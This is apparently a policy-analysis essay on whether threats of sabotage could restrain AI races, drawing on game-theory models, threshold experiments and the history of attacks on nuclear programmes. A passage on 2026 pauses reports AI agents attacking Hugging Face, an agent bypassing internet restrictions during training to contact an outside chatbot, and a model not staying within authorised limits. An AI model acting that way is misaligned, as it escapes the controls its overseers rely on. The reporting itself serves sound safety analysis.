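A developer may prefer that its rivals stay unsure how far its project has got. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a similar choice about weapons. A small power may secretly try to acquire advanced weapons, and may refuse inspections. A big power then decides whether to attack it. The big power's leader may be a "dove", who would never attack, a "hawk", who always would, or an "opportunist". An opportunist would attack if they knew the small power was unarmed, but not if they knew it was armed and thought its leader was probably normal rather than someone who might share the weapons with terrorists.

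Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of possible leaders are doves, 40% are opportunists and 20% are hawks. An attack would lower the small power's payoff by 20, or by 10 if it had the weapons. Trying to get them lowers its payoff by 2 and succeeds half the time.

If inspectors reveal everything, an unarmed small power faces a 60% chance of attack and an expected loss of 12, while an armed one faces a 20% chance and an expected loss of 2. Weapons would therefore save it 10. An attempt to get them succeeds half the time, so it is worth 5, and the small power tries because the attempt uses up only 2. If nobody can see what it has, weapons cannot deter an attack, but they still cut the loss from one from 20 to 10. Trying is then worth 5 multiplied by the chance of attack, so the small power should try only if that chance is above 40%.

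Baliga and Sjöström conclude that refusing inspections can substitute for having weapons. If weapons are expensive enough, the refusal makes even the opportunists better off, because the small power is less likely to arm. If weapons are cheap, some opportunists would rather have the information from inspections. In a version where the big power can send a message first, the small power is certain to try for weapons after a tough demand for inspections, but may not after a conciliatory message.

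Iraq under Saddam Hussein relied on doubt to deter attack. Saddam told his inner circle that he had no weapons of mass destruction, but refused to remove all suspicion because he thought his enemies would attack if they were sure he had none. The United States invaded in 2003, largely on the grounds that he had them, so doubt can also provoke an attack.

The model suggests that a demand to open data centres to inspectors might make a developer speed up before the inspectors arrived. But in the model the absence of weapons invites attack, whereas under MAIM an advanced project does, so a developer that could prove it was far from a recursion would have good reason to let inspectors in. The warning applies better to a state that has fallen behind and fears that a stronger rival would exploit its weakness if it found out. The inspectors in the model also never make mistakes, which nobody could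 promise for inspections of AI projects.

### Laboratory groups facing an uncertain danger

Economists have run experiments on how people behave when they know a dangerous threshold exists but not exactly where it is. They had climate change in mind, so the danger comes from nature rather than a hostile state.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten tokens costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every token contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few tokens, every member lost €15. Before deciding, the students made nonbinding announcements of how much they thought the group should contribute and how much they would contribute themselves.

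In ten groups the students knew the threshold was exactly 150 tokens, and in ten others they knew only the range, averaging 150 tokens, from which a computer would draw it afterwards.

| Tokens needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
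| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145 to 155 condition, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. A slightly wider range almost eliminated success, which is what Barrett and Dannenberg's model had predicted. A student who holds back one expensive token saves €0.95, which is its price less the €0.05 it would have paid back. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width $R$, that token changes the chance of losing €15 by $1/R$. Contributing the last token is worthwhile for the student only if

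$$\frac{15}{R} > 0.95$$

which means that $R$ must be below about 15.8. The range from 145 to 155 is narrow enough, and the range from 140 to 160 is not.

The developer in the ten-step example behaves similarly. If the line could be anywhere in twenty steps instead of ten, each early step would be less likely to cross it. The developer would take fourteen steps before stopping, with a 70% chance of having crossed the line by then. Vagueness can make a developer stop early, but only if the range of possible lines is fairly narrow.

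The same two economists had earlier compared two kinds of uncertainty in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Groups did about as well whether or not they knew how bad the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold was. This is the closest laboratory evidence comes to supporting a clear line with an open response. The match is only partial, because the students knew that crossing the threshold would bring a loss and were unsure only of its size.

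Real governments would know neither the threshold nor the odds of each possible threshold. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and groups did worst when they did not know even the odds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that some other studies found no significant difference between known and unknown odds.

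A threatener that starts with a vague line might clarify it later, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested something like this with 240 people from the University of Western Australia. They played in groups of six for ten rounds, starting with $40 each and contributing up to $4 a round. If a group's contributions fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and two sets of these groups got a more precise range halfway through.

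If the threshold had turned out to be $120, 90% of the groups that knew it would have succeeded, compared with 30% of those that stayed uncertain. Narrowing the range to between $84 and $156 made little difference, with 40% succeeding. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the figure to 70%, but with only ten groups in each condition, the increase could have been due to chance. This narrower range did clearly increase contributions in the second half of the game, but only two of the ten groups contributed the $132 that would have made them safe. Late clarification may therefore help if it is precise. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold at all, so a vague warning may still be better than none.

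These groups failed largely because each member hoped the others would pay. A single developer has nobody else to rely on, so the results are weak evidence of how a government would decide whether to stop its own project. They are more relevant to an industry with several companies. If China threatened to attack American data centres once American AI crossed an unclear line, each company would keep the full benefit of its next advance but bear only part of the danger. The American government would then have to restrain them all without being able to tell them how far they could go.

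The students in these experiments responded to incentives roughly as the theory predicts, although those in the uncertain groups contributed more than pure self-interest would suggest. The experiments cannot show how wide a government's uncertainty could be before a threat stopped working. The students stood to lose €15, had no intelligence or military advisers, and had no history with the source of the danger. The experiments also modelled a natural threshold, whereas a threatener chooses its own. A developer could ask the threatener to explain its line, probe it with small steps or retaliate, and anger might affect the developer's decision.

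### Vague threats that tie leaders' hands

Governments have much more experience naming an act and leaving the response open. *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (Sagan, 2000) examines American warnings against chemical and biological attacks. Before the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that the American people would demand "the strongest possible response" if Iraq used such weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oil fields or supported terrorism against the coalition. Bush had already decided privately not to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

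Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons in the 1991 Gulf War, and Iraqi officials later credited the nuclear threat. But Iraq set fire to the oil fields and ordered terrorist attacks, ignoring two of the three warnings in President Bush's letter to Saddam. Sagan also thinks the officials had reasons to lie, because it was less embarrassing to say that Saddam had spared his people a nuclear attack than that he had feared for his own position. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether ambiguity works.

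Sagan's main objection is that a threat commits the person who makes it, even if he has tried to keep his options open. He calls this the "commitment trap". In September 1962, Kennedy warned only that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. When it did, he told his advisers that he could have said in September that he didn't care, but since he had said otherwise, doing nothing would increase the danger.

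Other officials can make the trap worse. During the Gulf War, a Marine general told a reporter that the response to a chemical attack would be "something worse, something terrible", and later admitted he had made it up. In 1998 the commander of American nuclear forces told reporters that policy was to use nuclear weapons against "rogue states" that used weapons of mass destruction, which went well beyond the official position. Sagan thinks such remarks matter because a president may feel bound by what he believes others heard. A president who had vaguely warned China about an intelligence recursion might likewise feel obliged to order a strike he had never planned.

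This trap creates a danger that neither government chose, as Schelling's argument requires, but the developer may not realise the danger exists. It might conclude from a vague warning that the president had left himself a way out.

The French analyst Bruno Tertrais, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, replied that there is no trap if nobody has promised a nuclear response, and doubted that any president would use nuclear weapons to protect a reputation. His reply is persuasive for nuclear retaliation but less so for sabotage. Disabling a substation would be a much less serious step for a president than using a nuclear weapon, so concern for reputation could more easily affect the decision. In a later essay, Sagan proposed replacing ambiguous nuclear threats against biological attacks and cyberattacks with denial.

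In MIRI's 2025 account, the United States also does not say exactly what it would do if China attacked Taiwan, but the implied threshold is a large-scale military attack. An invasion fleet would be easy to recognise, and China would know it could back down by turning the ships around. With AI, the threatener would first have to find an act that both governments could recognise as easily.

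## Models of AI races under threat of sabotage

A developer that knows what would provoke a rival to sabotage its project can stop short of that point or hurry to finish before the rival acts. Stopping lowers the risk of an AI accident, and hurrying probably raises it. Economists and AI researchers have built several models of how rivals trade safety for speed, but most leave out sabotage, so applying them to threats takes some extra steps.

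### Why racers cut back on safety

The model that later work usually starts from comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Suppose:

1. $n$ is the number of teams.
2. $c$ is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and $\mu$.
3. $s$ is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
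4. $e$ is enmity. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The team with the highest $c-s$ wins, where $c$ is its capability and $s$ its level of precautions, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 from its own success, $1-e$ from another team's success and 0 from a disaster.

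If no team knows anybody's capability, even its own, each faces the same trade-off. Cutting safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by $\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $se$. The cut also makes the AI more dangerous in the one case in $n$ where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, $\mu=1$ and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to zero. With five teams at full enmity, it is 80%.

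A threat of sabotage could raise enmity in this race, since a state whose project is threatened has more reason to fear the other state's success. In the model, greater enmity makes all competitors less careful.

Carrying out the threat could be worse, because sabotage that only partly succeeds would make the race closer. In this model, if all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader always wins and sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by $e$. Under full enmity ($e = 1$), a leader with a capability of 0.9 and a rival at 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. If the rival's sabotage reduced the leader's capability to 0.5, the leader would still win, but with a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% risk. If the sabotage knocked the leader out completely, the rival would be free to take every precaution.

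These results depend on the assumption that a team can go faster by skipping precautions. When $\mu$ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking and the danger falls. The model also doesn't include time, so it doesn't capture the extra months for safety work that some people hope sabotage would provide.

### Whether rivals would hold back together

The researchers at RAND who wrote the next model look at two countries instead of teams. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let each country choose a baseline path or an accelerated one that moves resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country reaches AGI first. It gets $A$ and the other gets $B$. If either has accelerated, both also lose $c$, which stands for catastrophes such as losing control of the AI. A cautious country has a chance $x$ of beating an accelerating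 one, and $x$ is below one half. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays if

$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c$$

If this holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Otherwise, the countries can also hold back together, and neither would gain by accelerating alone. For example, if $A$ is 100, $B$ is 20 and $x$ is 0.25, the advantage of accelerating is worth 20. The countries can hold back together if $c$ is 30, but not if it is 10.

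In a longer version, the countries choose each round whether to accelerate or hold back until AGI arrives, and collect the benefits of ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Suppose $c$ is 10 and a country that accelerated alone would earn 1 less per round from ordinary progress than if both held back. Restraint then lasts only if the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below about 9%. Countries are most tempted to accelerate when AGI is close, which is also when a rival would most want to threaten them.

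A country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, however large $c$ is, because it will face the danger either way. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model around this point, in which two players decide when to deploy AGI in a race already under way. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe ruins both.

Suppose winning the race is worth 50, losing it is worth nothing, and whoever deploys has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each side loses 1,000. A player's expected loss is 107.5 if it deploys first and 150 if it lets its rival deploy. Deploying is better by 42.5, and would be by the same amount if each side lost a million in the catastrophe. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that a worse catastrophe makes the region larger. The result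 depends on the catastrophe being equally likely whoever deploys, so that waiting does not reduce the risk.

The developer can escape a threatened war, unlike an accident, by stopping even if its rival doesn't. In the RAND example with $c$ at 10, suppose the developer also faces a war that would cost it 100 and can happen only if it accelerates. If its rival is holding back, the developer should stop once the risk of war is above 10%. If its rival is racing too, the threshold is 20%, because stopping no longer avoids the accident risk. A rival that keeps racing while making the threat therefore has to create twice as much risk of war to make the developer stop.

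Sabotage could also help by making acceleration less effective. If it raised $x$ from 0.25 to 0.4, the advantage of accelerating would fall to 8, and the two countries could hold back together even with $c$ at 10. But the model has only two speeds, so neither country can react to a threat by going even faster.

### Whether winning alone is worth it

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic about restraint. Their players are the United States and China, and they assume that a superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. They argue that a race would then bring a high risk of war, of losing control of the AI, and of a few people seizing power at home. Each state therefore prefers that nobody races. They give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone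 gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table fits this description only if the second state's payoff comes first in each cell.)

They call this a trust dilemma, since each state will hold back if it trusts the other to. With their numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. The numbers are only an illustration, and a state that valued racing alone at 9 would need to be 50% sure that the other will hold back.

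Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also oppose racing but use a different payoff table. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind: 3 each if both states hold back, 4 for a lone racer, 0 for the state it leaves behind, and 2 each if both race. After considering the dangers, they lower the payoff when both race to 1 each. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, since a lone racer still does better than it would if both held back. Their case against racing therefore relies on an argument outside the table, that racing makes a rival more likely to race. They are unsure what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race.

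The two papers differ mainly on whether winning alone beats mutual restraint. A threat of sabotage makes winning alone less likely and more dangerous. If it made racing alone worth less than mutual restraint, it would turn the second paper's game into the first's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that "carefully crafted deterrence measures" might be a useful alternative to racing, though they put more weight on cooperation.

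Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state builds superintelligence because it fears its rival. The United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. A threat would deter it only by adding more than about an 11% chance of an equally bad war.

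### Sabotage as a move in the game

Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), does include sabotage. It models the United States and China in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth but each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root also includes risks that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its developers intend.

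The first result follows from the payoffs, which make sabotage attractive whatever the other side does. Sabotage in a one-shot game is also not a threat, because both sides choose at the same time and neither can make its choice depend on how the other behaves. The result supports the claim that MAIM is already the default condition better than the claim that MAIM could restrain anyone. Root's finding on repeated play contrasts with that of Abraham and colleagues, who show that repetition can support restraint if the countries value ordinary progress enough and can punish cheating.

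The idea that sabotage threats could sustain an agreement has mostly appeared in prose rather than in formal models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models research that creates a shared danger of disaster, cites the AI Futures Project among those who have outlined how such threats might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. In the paper's own model, rivals see a firm's internal progress only after a delay, which would complicate threats of sabotage.

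### Hurrying to finish before an attack

None of these models lets a developer rush because it expects an attack, but a small example shows when a developer would. Suppose a careful project takes two years and has a 5% chance of causing an accident, while a rushed one takes one year and has a 15% chance. Each year, sabotage stops the project with probability $z$.

Without sabotage, the careful project is better, since it succeeds 95% of the time and the rushed one 85%. If sabotage stops a project with probability $z$ each year, the careful project has to survive two years of attacks and succeeds with probability $0.95(1-z)^2$. The rushed one has to survive only one year and succeeds with probability $0.85(1-z)$. Rushing is better once $z$ is above about 11%.

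If the project is worth 50 and costs another 10 to finish, the developer gives up only when $z$ is above about 76%. Between 11% and 76%, sabotage makes the developer hurry but not stop. That range probably includes most of what real sabotage could achieve. A developer that feared accidents more would start to rush only at a higher $z$, above 22% if it thought an accident was as bad as success was good.

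The developer has less reason to hurry if the threatener attacks only reckless projects. The threatener would then have to find out how carefully the developer was working, which is harder than counting its chips.

A threat could affect the risk of accidents in at least nine ways. The table marks which of them a model supports.

| What the threat does | Accident risk | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the developer a deadline to beat | Higher | Modelled only in the example above |
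| Narrows the leader's lead | Higher | Follows from a race model |
| Drives the project into secrecy | Higher | Argued, but a race model suggests the opposite |
| Makes the developer spread work over many sites | Higher | Argued only |
| Makes the developer keep out outside testers | Higher | Argued only |
| Damages a model's safety through tampering | Higher | Argued only |
| Delays the project | Lower | Argued only |
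| Pushes the two sides to bargain | Lower | Modelled, but without sabotage |
| Persuades the developer to accept inspectors | Lower | Argued, but a race model suggests the opposite |

The case against secrecy is that outsiders cannot correct mistakes they never hear about. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that laws and public debate need openness as well as time. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a race is safer when the teams don't know each other's capabilities. With two teams at full enmity and $\mu=1$, learning them raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a team that can see a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. Inspections could have the same effect if they showed each side how close the other was without limiting what either could do. Tan expects verification to slow a race during development but to become unstable near the end, when one side could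 break out.

Outside testers need the same access to a model that a spy would want, so a developer that expected sabotage might admit fewer testers. If it also split its work among many sites to survive an attack, it would have more teams and systems to supervise. These effects seem likely, but nobody has estimated their size.

Tampering could be the most direct cause of an accident. An attacker who corrupted training data might intend only to make a model perform badly, but the corrupted data could also weaken its safety training. Developers might not notice, because a model can score well on capability tests while behaving dangerously in rare situations.

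The best argument for delay is that it could give safety researchers more time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. Sabotage that halved the speed would give them twice as long, provided it left them computers to work on and the developer did not move its safety staff to repairs.

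Katzke and Futerman describe a different problem that arises when a threatener holds back. A rival might not attack if it thought it could win the race itself. But this requires a close race in which both sides put almost everything into speed, so the developer would have no lead to give it time for precautions. Its rival may also take fewer precautions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that foreign governments that fear American dominance might develop AI more recklessly to keep up.

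In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got, and that a faster, more open race might be more stable. Brundage thinks the pace itself is the problem, because competition already leads companies to cut corners. Sabotage could worsen both problems by prolonging the uncertain period and making developers more secretive and hurried.

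### Adding the risk of war to the risk of an accident

Suppose the risk of an AI accident is 5% without a threat and 15% if the threat makes the developer rush. The threat also adds a 5% risk of war. These are assumed numbers, and the calculation treats an accident and a war as equally bad. A developer that continues then faces a total risk of

$$1-(0.85)(0.95) \approx 19\%$$

If both risks disappear when the developer stops, the threat brings the average total risk below the original 5% only if the developer stops more than about 74% of the time. Delaney's 60% chance that the United States would back down after serious Chinese attacks would not be enough.

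The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Share of projects the threat must stop |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| The developer continues without rushing | 49% |
| Sabotage halts half the projects that continue | 59% |
| A 2% risk remains after the developer stops | 83% |
| The threat carries a 20% risk of war | 84% |
| Accident risk is 20% without a threat and 30% with rushing | 40% |

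The last row explains much of the disagreement about MAIM. A government can justify a threat that often fails if it thinks a rival's project is already very dangerous, but not if it thinks accidents are unlikely.

A 5% risk of war may also be too small to stop anyone, since it is below the workable range for even the least valuable project considered earlier. A more frightening threat might stop more projects, but it would need to, because it is more dangerous each time it fails.

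The example also favors the threatener by assuming that stopping removes the risk of war. That is true if the developer gives in as soon as it hears the threat, but in brinkmanship the threatener usually has to create some danger first. If the whole 5% risk of war came before the developer could respond, the total risk would be at least 5% even if every developer stopped. The threat would then be pointless unless the accident risk was already above 5%.

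The two risks may not be independent either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. A developer that rushed in response to a threat might therefore raise both risks. Barnett and Scher instead expect a trade-off. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as lower in a world of sabotage threats than in one where governments barely regulate AI companies (medium instead of high), but the risk of war as higher (high instead of medium). These ratings are their judgement, not the output of a model.

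### Safety commitments and pauses in 2026

The closest real evidence on how competition affects safety work comes from companies. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), a new version of its safety policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model the leading team takes precautions in proportion to its lead. If sabotage eliminated Anthropic's lead, it would also remove the condition under which the company might pause.

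Later in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

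In September, an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

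Tan predicts that such "warning shots" will not slow a race in which the winner takes everything. The August pauses fit this prediction fairly well, because they were short and OpenAI began releasing its Astra model on 3 September. The September pause and the shelved release fit it less well. But Tan's model concerns the final decision to deploy AGI, and the companies may not have thought they were close to that decision.

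Some companies also seem willing to hold back if others do. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to control its pace and committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, 2026). This looks more like a trust dilemma than a prisoner's dilemma, though promising to admit evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

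All of this was commercial rivalry, and no foreign government is known to have threatened these companies with sabotage. A company that paused risked losing customers, but it could restart when it chose. A developer under threat would also have to consider that its rival might take a pause as a sign that the threat had worked, and make another. The developer might therefore be reluctant to pause even when its own safety staff wanted it to.

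## What nuclear programmes did after sabotage and strikes

Rival states have sabotaged and bombed nuclear programmes, which did not happen to the AI companies that paused work in 2026. The programmes' history is the closest record of how a government responds when somebody attacks a project it considers vital. The attackers mostly relied on denial, meaning they tried to physically stop the programmes, but fear of a wider war also affected what some of the governments did.

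### Sixteen attacks compared

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks did less, because attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were.

The finding about peacetime attacks rests on very few cases. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, count only two since 1941, Israel's strikes on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in 2007. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their facilities in one place. The Osirak raid deterred France from giving Iraq's programme any further help.

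Kreps and Fuhrmann point out that the attacks that delayed nuclear programmes came well before the threat was imminent, when an attacker has the weakest case under international law. A strike on a half-built AI data centre might likewise set the developer back further than one in the last weeks of a training run, but it would be harder to justify.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, studied attacks on nuclear programmes that governments made or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. It found that the prospect of retaliation did not deter attackers, and that governments were more likely to attack if they thought the target might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. This supports the claim that MAIM is already the default.

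Governments have usually attacked programmes that were still some way from building a bomb. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme during the Cold War but never did. That case probably resembles a threat between the United States and China over AI more closely than any of the actual attacks do.

### Osirak, 1981

Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak research reactor on 7 June 1981 to stop Iraq from using it to make plutonium for a bomb. *Revisiting Osirak*, a 2011 study by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer that drew on new Iraqi sources, found that the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme but also forced it to take a slower and harder technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, but Iraq was close to being able to build a nuclear weapon when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it.

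Iraq put more resources into its nuclear programme after the attack and hid more of it. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear site. American investigators who examined Iraq's weapons programmes after the 2003 invasion concluded that the raid, and Iraq's failure to replace the reactor, led to a more clandestine uranium programme by the mid-1980s. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes their report to rebut the "popular myth" that the raid succeeded.

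Other accounts judge the raid more favourably. History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* concedes that it did not dissuade Saddam, but argues that it delayed him. His scientists had made progress on a weapon design but still lacked the enriched uranium core when the Gulf War began. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) also describes the Osirak and al-Kibar raids as setbacks to the Iraqi and Syrian programmes.

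Much of this disagreement is about what Saddam would have done if Israel had not bombed the reactor. If he would have sought a bomb anyway, the raid probably delayed him by several years, but if not, it created the danger Israel wanted to prevent. Braut-Hegghammer's finding that Osirak was meant to develop know-how, not to make plutonium for weapons, counts against the raid. But Iraq would have needed that know-how if it later acquired a better reactor that inspectors could not monitor, so Israel was not entirely wrong about where the project might lead.

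Before Israel's 1981 raid, Iraq had kept its reactor despite pressure, including an Iranian air strike on the site in 1980. The raid did not start a wider war, but Iraq was already fighting Iran and has no border with Israel. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, lists all-out war among the possible consequences of such strikes, particularly against a neighbour.

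In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer suggests as a plausible hypothesis that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A state that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. One that is partway there may give up or rebuild, because rebuilding costs more but its leaders have a new reason to want a deterrent. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly, and too many powerful people have a stake in the programme to abandon it. If the hypothesis holds for AI, attacks on the United States or China are the most likely to backfire, because both have advanced programmes.

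### Stuxnet and the blackout at Natanz

Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Power stations typically need less than 5%, and weapons about 90%. According to *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, Stuxnet made nearly 1,000 of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges unusable.

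The loss of about one machine in nine seems to have had little effect on output. A report quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn found that Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge programme at Natanz in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but did not delay the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium. The Cato Institute puts that stock at 839 kilograms in 2008 and 8,271 kilograms in 2013. It also quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay's view that Stuxnet at best produced a "temporary slow-down" in the rate of enrichment.

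Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, goes further and argues that Stuxnet may have helped Iran on balance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* gives two of her reasons: Iran became more careful about protecting its facilities, and other countries relaxed because they believed the programme had suffered a major setback. She considers the evidence of serious damage circumstantial, but accepts that enrichment might have grown even faster without the attack. Some delay is therefore possible, though the record makes a long one unlikely.

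Stuxnet did not test whether threats work, because its makers kept it secret and demanded nothing. International inspectors kept their access to Natanz, which is partly why outsiders can argue about the numbers. Like most cyberattacks, Stuxnet did not lead to a war.

Iran responded more sharply to sabotage at Natanz on 11 April 2021, when an explosion cut the power and damaged centrifuges. It blamed Israel. On 13 April it told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, that it would begin enriching uranium to 60%, and it started within a week of the explosion. Its highest level until then had been 20%, so the increase moved Iran closer to a bomb despite the loss of centrifuges.

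The sabotage may not have been the only reason. Iran was negotiating with the United States over the 2015 agreement that had limited its programme, and uranium enriched to 60% was useful for bargaining. But if a rival corrupted an AI developer's training run, the developer could respond similarly by handing more of its research to AI systems, both to make up the lost time and to show that sabotage would not work.

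### What threats changed before the bombs fell

At least once, a threat seems to have changed Iran's programme without an attack. Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, writes that Iran halted its secret weapons programme in 2003 because of international pressure and the risk of military attack. It then turned to hedging, in which a state acquires the means to build a bomb quickly but does not build one. A developer that feared sabotage might similarly develop everything it needed for an intelligence recursion without starting one.

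For two decades this seemed to work for Iran. Then, in April 2024, Israel and Iran attacked each other directly, and the officer in charge of defending Iran's nuclear sites warned that an Israeli attack on them could make Iran rethink its policy of not building nuclear weapons. Brewer describes this as an attempt to deter an attack by threatening to build the bomb. Iranian officials publicly gave different red lines for changing the policy, ranging from an attack on Iranian soil to a threat to the state's survival. By early 2025 Israel had crossed nearly all the more specific ones, and Iran had not built a weapon.

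Iran made fewer threats as the danger grew, which Brewer takes as a sign that its leaders thought they were inviting an attack. Iran turned to diplomacy and let tensions cool. But its scientists were secretly doing more work that could help build a bomb, including computer modelling and research on explosives and metals. In late 2024 or early 2025 they reportedly began looking at a crude device, presumably because it would be quicker to make. Brewer calls this work a key factor in Israel's decision to attack in June 2025.

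This sequence resembles the earlier example of an AI developer that hurries its project because it expects sabotage. Fear of attack made Iran look for a faster, cruder route, which gave Israel more reason to attack. Iran is one case, and much of what outsiders know about its secret work comes from American and Israeli intelligence.

Fear of a wider war held the attackers back for a while. In October 2024 Israel bombed Iran's missile factories and air defences but left its enrichment plants alone. Brewer attributes this mainly to the United States, which urged Israel to avoid nuclear and oil sites to contain the war. American officials also worried that Iran might respond by building a bomb. The shared danger of a wider war therefore protected Iran's nuclear programme instead of pressuring Iran to stop it.

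Iran was cautious too. It warned of its missile and drone attack in April, which helped Israel and its partners intercept most of it, and played down the damage that Israel did in October. According to Brewer, if Iran held back too much, its attack would fail, but if the attack succeeded too well, Israel's response might escalate beyond Iran's control.

### The strikes of June 2025 and their aftermath

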